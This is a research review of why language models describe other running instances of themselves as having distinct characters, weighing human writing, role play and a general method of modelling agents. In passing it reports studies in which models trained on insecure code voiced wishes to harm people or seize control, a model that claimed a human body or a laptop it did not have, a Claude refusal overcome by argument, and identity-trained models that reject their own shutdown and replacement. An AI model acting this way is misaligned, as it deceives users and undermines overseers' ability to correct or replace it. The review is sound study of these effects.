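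*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) came closest to measuring descriptions of others. The researchers wrote four sets of documents about how people use AI chatbots, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios. The sets differed mainly in the users' motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or just finishing the task. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3 32B on each set.

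The copy trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. For example, one user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband get a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance, while this copy described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation or gaining an advantage appeared in 36% of this copy's descriptions, compared with 8% or less for the others.

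Sad training stories alone do not explain the result. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on sad stories in which nobody was to blame, and only 4% of these models' descriptions portrayed the user as manipulative. The suspicious copy was also still willing to take risks. In a game where it could send up to $10 and hope for a return, it sent $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

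A small amount of text was enough to change the model's beliefs. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the finetuning text, the model endorsed the documents' account of users 64% of the time, up from 13% with web text alone. The documents were about people, but the copy trained on exploitative users also expected less money back from AI agents than the copy trained on helpful users. This result may not hold for other models, because a version of OLMo 3.1 trained in the same way sent less money without expecting less back.

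Kumar and colleagues also gave the models a history of each user's earlier requests. An exploitative history made the other copies 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to see bad intentions in ambiguous requests, but made no difference to the suspicious copy. The suspicious copy already saw bad intentions in 99% of ambiguous requests without any history, which left little room for an increase, so this result doesn't show that a reputation overrides behaviour.

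The experiment shows that a model can attribute a character to someone because of what it has read about similar people. But the model described human users, and none of these studies had a model describe another running instance.

### Agents with no reputation

Guo and Xu's numbered agents are the main problem for this explanation. Nobody had written anything about Agent 3, yet the other agents decided which jobs suited it.

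One reply is that human writing also contains the general habit of describing people by their traits. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the tendency to give too much weight to someone's character and too little to their situation. For example, managers writing performance reviews seldom attribute a good year to luck. A model trained on thousands of these reviews may likewise infer that an agent is talented because it succeeded, even when the agent is identified only by a number. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) suggests that models may pick up this habit from human writing, although its aim was to reduce the bias rather than trace its source.

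Some models explain events in this way. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) asked three models to explain people's successes and failures. The two larger models tended to cite effort and ability, while the smallest cited luck and task difficulty more often. All three blamed failure on the person more often when the scenario included someone else for comparison, and Guo and Xu's office always included such a person.

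The reply keeps the explanation but makes it much weaker. Models can learn from text the word "talented" and the habit of using it after a success, but only the events of a particular run can make Agent 3 the data scientist instead of Agent 4. The colleagues are then applying something they learned from text to new evidence, rather than repeating what people have written about anyone, and that is true of nearly everything a language model does.

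Researchers can still test the weaker version, because they can change the habit in the training text as well as the reputations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models trained only on old writing, including GPT-1900 and Talkie, whose text ends in 1930, so their pretraining includes nothing about chatbots. If these models described numbered machines as having distinct characters, and no modern conversations had slipped in during post-training, then the habit would not depend on writing about chatbots.

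Old novels are full of characters with lasting traits, so testing the role of writing about people would take a different experiment. Researchers could adapt Kumar and colleagues' method and write two sets of stories with the same events. The narrator would attribute successes to talent in one set and to circumstances in the other. If the habit comes from the text, models trained on the stories about circumstances should be less likely to conclude that Agent 3 has a natural talent for data science.

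## Is the model playing a part?

A model can learn from human writing to call someone "cautious", but that can't determine which of five identical Avalon players gets the label. On the role-play account, the scene determines who gets it, because a game with five named players needs five characters and the model writes lines in which they differ.

### Continuing a scene

A chatbot conversation is built much like a script. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the hidden text that developers put before the user's first message. This text introduces a dialogue, describes the assistant and gives some sample exchanges, with the speaker's name before each line. The model then predicts the next token, as it would for any text. If it has learned well from human writing, the most likely continuation is something the described character would say.

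Shanahan and colleagues had one assistant and one user in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a group. Players in stories about games of deception have temperaments, and the other players comment on them. A model in Eve's role is therefore likely to describe Bob's play as conservative, whether or not it has been. The reasoning also applies to the numbered agents in Guo and Xu's office, since office stories often have a reliable colleague and an incompetent one. Luck in the early rounds could decide which agent gets which role.

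An actor in a scripted play knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser, who works out the character along the way. Many characters are consistent with the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this range of possible characters a superposition. One way to write it is as a weighted average over characters k:

P(next token | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(next token | context, k)

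This describes the model's output rather than its workings, since Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents the characters separately.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may never choose an object and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers.

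A researcher could do the same with Eve's remark by regenerating it fifty times from the same context. If the remark called Bob conservative in some versions and reckless in others, the model had no stable description of him and was inventing one each time. If it called him conservative nearly every time, something in the weights or the context must support the description, though it might only be an earlier note that used the same word. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a similar check for false statements. Invented answers should vary a lot when regenerated, while mistakes that reflect what the model has learned should stay much the same.

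They wrote mainly about base models, which have had only pretraining, and say it is unclear how well the account fits models after further training. The players in the Avalon tournament had gone through post-training, as have nearly all models people talk to.

### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, extend the account to those models. In their persona selection model, a language model learns many characters during pretraining, because predicting human writing requires keeping track of the people in it. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. Marks and colleagues say the idea is not original to them and cite Shanahan's work among its sources.

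The selection works roughly like updating on evidence. Each training example pairs an input x with a response y, and the update depends on what sort of character would give that response:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose developers train a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. As an invented example, say the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character would write such code half the time, and a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. One training example raises that probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%.

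Real training is less tidy, but something similar happens. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The same training did not have this broad effect when the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code. The formula explains the difference. A helpful character would also write insecure code on request, so the examples are weak evidence of which character is writing. The comparison is good evidence for this account because the responses were essentially the same in both cases and only what they implied about the character differed.

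Some odd behaviour also makes sense if the model is playing a human-like character. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to make either claim. Both claims are about the model itself, but a model playing a human-like character could just as easily describe another instance as having a temperament.

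Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. The axis exists before post-training. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant end makes models respond as if they were not AI assistants, and emotional conversations can move it partway in the same direction.

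Marks and colleagues point out that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some patterns appear only after post-training, though they made up less than 1% of the total in one study. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only updates the model's beliefs about the character.

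### What might lie behind the persona

If the Assistant is a character, something has to produce it. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and do not settle on one.

| View | What produces the Assistant | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster) | A model with alien goals of its own, which wears the Assistant as a mask | It could bend the part or drop it |
| Actor | Another human-like persona | A faithful actor changes nothing, but an unfaithful one may use the part for its own ends |
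| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to present | It may serve a goal that no persona has, such as keeping users engaged |
| Narrative | A simulation of a whole story with the Assistant in it | The plot may change the character, for example by corrupting it |
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | All the goals belong to the characters |

The narrative view fits particularly well when a model describes instances as different from each other. Stories contrast their characters, so a model simulating a story about a team might make one member bold and another careful for the sake of the story. On the operating-system view, a remark that Bob is conservative would be the opinion of the character who makes it.

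In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had a model write someone else's lines. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model was usually close to even.

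The coin belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues note that most of the views are compatible with this. The model itself may share the Assistant's preferences, it may expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes.

Leakage would matter a great deal for descriptions of other instances. A model predicting what another agent wants might attribute the Assistant's own preferences to that agent. It would then attribute the same preferences to every instance, which would often be correct for copies of itself. But leakage would not explain why Eve thought Bob was more conservative than Diana.

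### Parts from the prompt and parts from training

A prompt can cast a model as a suspicious player in the game Avalon, while post-training casts it as the Assistant. If the model describes other instances' styles as part of playing the Avalon role, it should stop when the prompt changes, whereas a habit that belongs to the Assistant should persist across prompts.

Prompts can create differences between copies. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) compares two long conversations that Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. He opened one with a whisper, marked by asterisks. Claude whispered back, and whenever he left out the whisper, so did Claude. He set up the other as a command line for an imaginary computer with godlike powers. There Claude played deities and shouted in capital letters, which it never did in the whispered conversation.

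A reader of both transcripts could accurately call one instance measured and the other ecstatic, but the two had the same weights, and Shanahan had asked for most of the difference. Shanahan and Singler say that he improvised the command-line prompt, so it is hard to tell what effect each part had.

The Assistant did not disappear entirely under these roles. Late in the command-line conversation, Claude refused to go further into "total annihilation and ego death" because it might be psychologically unhealthy or dangerous, a concern that fits a careful assistant better than an ecstatic god. Shanahan replied that there would be no later consequences because the instance would cease to exist when the conversation ended, and this argument eventually persuaded Claude to carry on.

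The model can also stop playing its part when the text isn't formatted as a dialogue. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as a user's message, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. But when they gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a dialogue, it always changed the subject. So even a trait that post-training has made very stable across ordinary conversations may depend on the dialogue format, and researchers have to test which traits depend on it.

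### One Claude describes another

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) includes an exchange from the whispered conversation. Shanahan asked Claude to suppose that he was having a similar conversation with another instance of Claude in another window, and asked which of them was the real Claude. Claude replied that the other instance "likely feels just as real and authentic to itself" as this one did, and called the two of them "equally valid expressions of Claudeness".

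The conversation had led Claude toward this answer, though on its own it may look like a considered opinion about another instance. Shanahan's opening message told Claude that no one would see its words if it whispered, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about Charlie, an AI assistant that hides its hopes and fears from the organisation watching it. The context then included a story about an AI with a secret inner life, and Claude's next answers described its own consciousness in similar terms. Shanahan also told Claude that it was being too tentative and urged it to be more adventurous in conveying its "true nature".

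He had also asked what Claude meant by "I". Claude said that each conversation "sparks a new 'me' into existence". To be consistent with that, it had to treat a second conversation as having its own "me". He then described the other conversation as similar and gave no reason to rank either instance above the other.

Claude had seen nothing the other instance wrote, so it could only reason from its own case when it described them both. Part of that description was probably right, because a second instance given the same whispered opening would very likely have called itself real too. Whether either instance feels anything is a separate question, and Shanahan cautions that we need not take such words as expressions of an inner life.

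The exchange fits the role-play account, but it doesn't favour that account over simpler ones. Anyone who knew that two copies were having similar conversations could conclude that neither was more real than the other. To find out how much the role contributed, Shanahan would have had to ask a fresh instance the same question without the whispering, the story or the encouragement.

### Telling a model what it is

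A role also includes an idea of who is playing it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot playing a character under threat might try to save its hardware, every running instance of itself, or only the instance in the conversation. This choice determines which agents count as others.

The Artificial Self, a 2026 research project on AI identity, used system prompts to describe models as a single instance, the weights, all running instances collectively, a character, a family of models, or a model together with its tools and memory. A minimal prompt contained only the model's name and a statement that it was an AI assistant. Each of 13 models then rated, from 1 to 5, how it would feel about keeping its identity or switching to each of the others.

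Models with any of the six fuller identities rated their own between 4.5 and 5.0 on average, and picked it as their favourite 75% to 96% of the time. With the minimal prompt, they preferred to switch identities 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 models rated the character identity highest. So the models largely accepted the part they were given, but they also had preferences of their own. The identity on offer explained 22% to 55% of the variation in a model's ratings, and the identity it already had explained 15% to 55%, so neither the training nor the prompt clearly had more influence.

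The project also tested whether models rate an identity lower when it is incoherent. On a scale from −2 to 2, 15 models gave the weights identity an average rating of 0.59 and a reworded version 0.58. They gave −1.72 to a contradictory version, which told the model both that each instance was fully itself and that each was a separate being.

A follow-up experiment found that models rate a contradictory identity more favorably when it is their own. It tested five models on contradictory versions of all six identities. Each original still scored higher on average than its contradictory version. But when a model's system prompt contained a contradictory identity, that identity got the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of identity and alternatives. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this, because they always rated their own identity highest. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified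 the contradictions, but sometimes treated them as a deliberate test and endorsed the rest of the description.

We might expect an actor to treat a badly written part this way. It could also be a preference for leaving things as they are, since GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 often judged the other identities against their current one. The experiments measured how models rated identities for themselves, so they don't show whether a model that identifies with the collective would describe a copy differently from one that identifies with a single instance.

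Hao and Ho came closer to that question and used training instead of prompts. Models without this training almost never accepted an identical deployment as themselves. Models trained to identify with their weights usually did, as did those trained to identify with their goal (80% of answers) or their preferences (83%). Models trained to identify with their family did so in only 39% of answers, but their negative answers typically described both deployments as part of one lineage.

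The training used 1,200 short dialogues for each identity, with no preferences, intentions or value judgements in them. The models nevertheless applied their new identities to decisions that the dialogues had never mentioned. In one scenario, a maintainer wanted to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to another deployment:

| What "I" means | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
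|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Single instance | 11% | 5% |

The untrained models' apparent preference for an unrelated replacement comes almost entirely from one of the five models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which approved an identical replacement 16% of the time and an unrelated one 93% of the time. The trained models' preferences are much clearer. A model that identifies with its weights loses little if the same weights keep running elsewhere.

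These results fit the idea that post-training can select a part that the model keeps playing in new situations. They do not show how firmly the model holds to that part, because no scenario put a conflicting identity in the system prompt. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, and their models chose from fixed options. When asking about the identical deployment, they told the models that its process was "independent of yours", which may have encouraged the untrained models to call it a different individual.

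### What the account has to predict

If everything a model writes is role play, no output can be evidence against the role-play account. On that account, Eve is playing a shrewd observer when she says that Bob plays conservatively, and she would have been playing a careful scientist if she had said that five copies of one model can't differ in character. Shanahan and colleagues write that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", but they offer this as a way of talking about models without treating them as people, not as a way to predict when a model will describe another agent's style.

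Calling a remark role play does not make it false or insincere. An actor who plays a doctor can still give a correct diagnosis. Shanahan argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that little distinguishes role play from authenticity in a simple chatbot. If so, it is more useful to ask what would make the remark change than whether it is role play.

We can test the idea that the model is playing a part only if we specify the part in advance and predict how the model's descriptions will change with the frame, meaning the setting in which the prompt presents the evidence. Suppose a model reads the same votes from 50 games, either as the history of five named players or as logs from five runs of a program. Both frames contain the same evidence about who was cautious.

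If the model describes temperaments because the prompt gives it a part to play, it should do so often when the prompt presents other instances as players and rarely when the prompt presents them as program runs. The descriptions should also suit the part, so a model cast as a suspicious player should describe more instances as scheming than one cast as a friendly commentator. If neither the presentation nor the part makes much difference, this explanation is wrong.

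If the habit belongs to the Assistant, the model should describe temperaments at a similar rate in both frames, as long as the Assistant is answering. The rate should change when post-training gives the Assistant a different character. A base model continuing the same logs should show the habit less. If the base model describes the runs in the same way, post-training did not create the habit.

The Avalon tournament can't distinguish between these versions, because its players were playing Avalon throughout. They referred to earlier games much less often when the prompt did not ask for observations about style, but that prompt changed only the request and kept the game frame the same.

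The descriptions might also match the agents' actual behaviour in every frame. If one agent really were more cautious than the others, and the model identified it equally well whether the agents were presented as players, program runs or anonymous numbers, role play could still explain the tone of the remarks. But it would not explain why the model singled out that agent as cautious.

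## Is it a general way of predicting agents?

An observer that identifies the more cautious of two agents in every frame must be relying on what the agents did. A language model that can do this may have a general method for predicting agents and may simply apply it to copies of itself.

### What "structural" can mean

A model may have learned specific statements, such as that Claude is kind, and repeat them when the name comes up. Or it may have learned a procedure that turns any agent's record into a description. We can call the second explanation structural, though every explanation depends on training, because training sets the weights.

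Language models learn both facts and methods from text. For example, a model can learn that Paris is the capital of France, which it can only repeat, and how to add, which it can apply to two numbers that nobody has added before.

If a structural explanation is right, the procedure works on anything with a record of behaviour, including Agent 3 in Guo and Xu's office. The descriptions should then depend more on what agents have done than on their names. The descriptions could still be wrong, since a general procedure can rest on a bad assumption.

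The procedure might summarise behaviour as traits, or it might use the model's representation of itself to predict others. Or the model might merely follow a grammatical pattern that puts an agent before verbs such as "want" and "think".

### Summing up behaviour as traits

Suppose an observer wants to predict whether an agent will succeed at its next task. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can represent what the observer believes about the agent's success rate before seeing any results. It works as if the observer had already seen a successes and b failures. After s successes in n tasks, the estimated success rate is:

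(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both start at 0.80, the true rate in Guo and Xu's office. Beta(8, 2) suits a population whose success rates vary quite widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and Beta(80, 20) suits one whose rates vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The table shows the estimates for an agent that succeeds in all ten attempts and another that succeeds in six of ten, both of which can happen by luck alone.

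| What the observer believes beforehand | Ten in ten | Six in ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents vary widely, Beta(8, 2) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Agents vary a little, Beta(80, 20) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Agents are identical | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The arithmetic in the top row is correct. If agents varied that much, 0.90 and 0.70 would be the best estimates. But an observer who is certain that the agents are identical has only one rate to estimate, and both records are evidence about it. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, the combined record of 16 successes in 20 gives (8 + 16) / (10 + 20), or 0.80, for both agents. An observer who knows the agents are identical and still calls one more able has failed to use that fact.

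An agent in the office that did not know its colleagues all had the same odds could therefore reasonably rate them differently. Its ratings would be false, but they would be sensible guesses about a more varied workforce.

Replacing the estimate with a trait word loses information. "Unreliable" could mean six successes in ten tasks or sixty in a hundred, which give estimates of 0.70 and 0.62 from a Beta(8, 2) prior. An agent that reads only the word can't tell how much evidence it is based on. This may have helped the stored labels in Avalon persist.

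A network can learn this kind of inference without any human text. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained an observer network to watch simple programs move around a grid and predict their next action. Each program had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

In one population, almost every program had one action it nearly always took, while the programs in another were much more erratic. By Bayes' rule, an observer that has seen a program move left once should put the chance of another left move at about 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. The networks came close to the best possible predictions for the populations they trained on. A network trained on several populations also learned to take into account which one a program probably came from.

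This is good evidence that trait-like summaries do not depend on human ideas about character. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the network a separate part, the "character net", to condense each program's past behaviour into a few numbers, so keeping a summary was part of the design and not something the network learned to do. The programs also differed from one another. If they had been identical, the network would have predicted best by ignoring their individual records, and training would probably have taught it to do so.

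### Agents that profile their partners

Trait summaries can help language models work together. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents review their history after each interaction and rate every partner from 1 to 7 on four warmth traits, such as trustworthiness and maliciousness, and four competence traits, such as ability and reliability. The agent also wrote down its evidence for each rating, and the whole profile went into its context for the next decision.

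Qwen3 8B first played 50-round games against scripted opponents. Each script set the opponent's probability of choosing the cooperative action, which counted as its warmth, and its probability of carrying out its choice successfully, which counted as its competence. The opponents therefore had real traits, and the researchers could check the model's judgements against them.

Profiles made those judgements more accurate. The F1 score for recognising whether an opponent was cooperative rose from 0.43 to 0.73 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.52 to 0.81 in the stag hunt, where a player can take a small safe payoff alone or try for a larger one that requires both players. Profiles also reduced how far agents fell short of the best possible payoff, by 42% in the prisoner's dilemma and by 77% (from 65% to 15%) in the stag hunt.

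Abdurahman and colleagues then used four scenarios from MultiAgentBench, a set of tests for groups of agents, and reported performance gains of 3% to 29%. When Qwen3 8B agents used their own profiles, their score rose from 43.3 to 55.8 in Werewolf, a hidden-role game like Avalon, but only from 59.1 to 60.5 in bargaining. In one of two coding set-ups, it fell slightly, from 57.4 to 56.8.

In Werewolf, the agents rated villagers 0.75 points higher than werewolves on trustworthiness. The inferred difference was real, but it came from the roles in that game and wouldn't predict who would be trustworthy in the next one. In coding and research, the acting agents in a run shared a model, so any differences had to come from their instructions, tools, histories or luck. Those scenarios had no independent measure of each agent's ability. An agent may well benefit from noticing that a teammate's code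 is broken, but that doesn't necessarily mean the teammate is an unreliable programmer.

Some profiles also went beyond the evidence. One attributed a scripted opponent's choices to "self-interest, not sabotage", but the script had no interests and simply cooperated with some probability. Profiles could make agents slow to notice a change. When the researchers switched the opponent's traits halfway through a stag hunt, agents with profiles scored 0.59 for recognising its new competence, compared with 0.71 for agents without them. The prompt had told agents to look for dominant patterns instead of isolated events, which may have caused some of this delay.

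Agents without profiles had the same history and instructions to reason about it, but their F1 score for recognising cooperation was 0.02 when opponents in the prisoner's dilemma behaved a little unpredictably. If Qwen3 8B already summed up its partners accurately as traits, asking it to do so should have added little. The study is good evidence that trait summaries are useful, so training could favour them, but it doesn't show that models form them without being asked. Larger models may do so more readily.

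### False differences from limited exploration

A procedure that estimates each agent separately can produce lasting errors when its own choices determine what it sees next. Earlier work by Bai and colleagues used limited exploration to explain how people come to think one group is better than another. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2024) extended this explanation to stereotypes with more than one dimension, such as "competent but untrustworthy". Guo and Xu took the idea for their workplace from this research.

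The simulated manager in the 2024 study makes 40 hires from four groups whose members all have a 90% chance of success at every job. It starts with no preference, updates its estimates by Bayes' rule and tends to pick the group that seems most likely to succeed. It also generalises between similar jobs, so a bad experience with a doctor counts against hiring a vet from the same group. These managers hired less equally across the groups and formed more distinct estimates of them than managers who hired at random.

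The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment with 1,310 people and 20 real jobs. Those who chose whom to hire rated the groups as further apart in trustworthiness and competence than those who watched a mayor hire at random. One participant decided the Tufas were competent but not warm and the Wekis were warm but incompetent. In another experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues offered a bonus for diverse hires, lowered the success rate or made some groups temporarily unavailable. Each change made hiring more varied and the ratings more similar.

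The simulated manager was given no descriptions of any group and belonged to none of them, so false descriptions of character can arise without human prejudice. But it estimated each group separately, just as the observer with the Beta(8, 2) prior estimates each agent separately. A manager that treated the groups as identical would have had no basis for preferring one.

False expectations can also create real differences in behaviour. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) studied simulated agents that learned through rewards to collect and trade resources. Agents whose skills did not match their group's stereotype often failed to trade when they offered what they were good at collecting. Stereotyped behaviour could therefore continue after the original differences between the groups had disappeared. A newcomer could easily mistake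 the pattern in what each group sold for a difference in skill.

### Using oneself as a model of others

People sometimes predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This method should work especially well for a language model predicting copies of itself. It could also help explain the ranking in Kim's guessing game, if models started from their own reasoning when predicting "AI models like you". But this method would mainly produce shared attributions.

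The method requires the model to represent itself in some way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats self-recognition as evidence that post-trained models represent themselves. Some of these models can tell their own writing from that of humans and other models, while base models can't. But recognising its own writing is much easier for a model than predicting its own behaviour, which models did poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

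Researchers can look for representations of self and others in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a direction for a trait, they typically average the activations from responses that show the trait and subtract the average from responses that do not. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this for 240 traits. Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which is known as steering.

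In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared a direction for Qwen 2.5 7B's own altruism with one for the altruism it expects from others. They derived the first direction from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In a game where the model could share $100 with another agent, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering. The direction for expected altruism changed the model's predictions of what another agent would give more than the direction for its own altruism did.

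If the model only projected its own generosity onto others, the same direction should have worked equally well for both. Sun and Zhang conclude that the two representations are partly distinct. Some projection is still possible because the representations overlap. The two directions also came from differently worded scenarios, which could explain part of the difference.

Larger models can also represent themselves and others separately without using a special representation for themselves. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using dialogues in which each speaker's emotion varied independently. The model represented the current speaker's emotion in much the same way whether that speaker was the Assistant or the user. It represented the other speaker's emotion along a nearly unrelated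 direction, which was also much the same whether that speaker was the Assistant or the user.

The pattern held when the researchers replaced the Assistant and the user with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model used the same features for the Assistant as for everyone else, and those features depended on who was speaking. This suggests that, at least for emotions, the model has a general method for tracking agents rather than one that starts from a special representation of itself.

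Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of each character's emotional state and found no convincing one. The model may instead retrieve this information from the earlier text when needed. If traits work similarly, GPT-5.1 might have reconstructed Eve's model of Bob from its notes each time it was relevant.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied traits directly. It gave Qwen3 32B 10,000 lists of eight invented characters, each described in four sentences that hinted at one trait, such as patience or curiosity. A probe could identify a character's trait almost perfectly from the model's activations during that character's description. It could also usually identify the previous character's trait, which the model encoded along a different direction. The results were no different when the user and the assistant described themselves.

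A model can therefore represent a trait before anyone asks about it, though these texts were character sketches, which are mostly about personality. The probe may also have detected calm or adventurous imagery instead of a judgement about the person. And the model did not always use the information the probe could find. To answer a question such as who in the story was tall, it used the activations from that character's own description, not the copy stored with the next character.

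Steering is a better test of whether a model uses a representation. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gave Mistral 7B stories about people with true or false beliefs. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk and does not see a coworker replace it with almond milk. Probes could read what was actually true from many parts of the model, and could read Noor's belief with over 80% accuracy from a smaller group of parts.

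Steering Mistral towards the character's point of view raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions had no effect. The result was weaker in DeepSeek 7B. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell, and the share of stories where it got both right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may mostly have changed which answer DeepSeek tended to give.

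The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper is an all-knowing observer of the story, so the experiment does not show that a model represents its own character. None of these studies examined how a model represents another running instance of itself.

### Grammar

Grammar might partly explain the trait descriptions. Verbs such as "want", "think" and "prefer" need a subject, and when a model explains a vote, the obvious subject is the agent that cast it. "Bob wants a safe team" may just be a convenient way to describe the vote. People talk about markets in the same way when they say investors' money "wants" a safe home.

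Grammar could make such remarks more common, but it can't determine which agent gets which trait. It also doesn't explain effects that appear without any sentences about the agent. The models in Kim's game changed their guesses, which were only numbers. In Abdurahman and colleagues' Werewolf games, the agents' ratings helped predict later votes, and an agent rated more malicious was more likely to be voted out.

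Models can also lose track of which agent does what, so a grammatical description can be about the wrong agent. Bogdan and Lindsey told models that Alice prepares and Bob consumes food, while Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and then asked what Bob prepares. GPT-4o and several other large models struggled with questions like this, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them.

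### A human prior

The strongest objection to the structural explanation is that a procedure learned from human text may include human assumptions about stable character. In the Beta example, the prior would include these assumptions. People's abilities vary, so a model that learned from writing about people might start with a prior like Beta(8, 2) and apply it to copies of itself. The procedure would be general, but the mistake would come from treating copies like people.

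People's sense of which traits go together also appears in a model's activations. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77.4 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters to work out which traits people tend to see together. They then had Qwen 2.5 7B write as characters with opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, and extracted a direction in its activations for each of 385 pairs.

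The relationships between the model's directions correlated at 0.77 with those in the human ratings. Two main dimensions corresponded to warmth and competence. Naming famous characters in the prompts helped but was not essential. On 220 traits where the researchers could compare the methods, the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without.

The same directions also worked when the model was reading. Geng and colleagues applied them to quotations from 256 other characters, and the resulting personality profiles agreed with human ratings. So the features that the model uses to play a kind character also help it recognise one, although the model may already have known some of these characters.

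This only partly supports the objection. Knowing that people who seem kind also tend to seem patient is different from assuming that a kind agent will stay kind. Geng and colleagues measured how traits go together, not how long a model expects them to last or how much it expects agents to vary.

*Talent or Luck?* comes closer to those assumptions, since its larger models tended to explain events by the person's effort and ability. But Nakayashiki's models also drew the wrong lesson when a tool failed through bad luck, so overreacting to bad luck does not require an assumption about anyone's character.

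Rabinowitz and colleagues' network shows that a procedure like this can arise without human text, but language models could still have acquired theirs from such text, so the network alone does not answer the objection. A better answer would show that a model adjusts its assumptions to fit the agents it observes. If it learns that agents vary widely, its estimates for ten in ten and six in ten should stay well apart. The estimates should move closer together if it learns that agents vary little, and become equal if it learns that they are identical.

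If the estimates became equal for identical tools but stayed different for identical agents, the model would be applying a special assumption about character. If they became equal for both, it would matter much less that the procedure came from human text.

A test of the fundamental attribution error could measure the assumption about character more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which a model reads about a controversial action, either as the one who did it or as an observer, and then rates explanations based on character and on circumstances. The bias is greatest when the model blames circumstances for its own action and character for someone else's. Researchers could replace the other party with a copy of the model that has the same context. The copy would have been just as likely to act that way, so a model that understood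 this should rate the explanations the same way in both cases.

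## What controls would separate the explanations?

All three explanations fit when Eve calls Bob conservative. Human writing contains many cautious players, the game casts Eve as a teammate with opinions, and Bob's earlier votes may have looked cautious. The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one part of the situation and keeps the rest the same.

The table gives those predictions for an observer, a model that reads a record of other agents' actions and then describes those agents. Each column assumes that only one explanation applies. The last column is the structural explanation, in which one procedure works on any agent's record.

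| Control | Human writing | Playing a part | General method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle names across the same logs | Descriptions follow familiar names | Each name gets its own character, whatever its log | Descriptions follow the logs |
| Change the label on a log | Descriptions match what people write about that kind of agent | Fewer traits for programs than for people | Little change |
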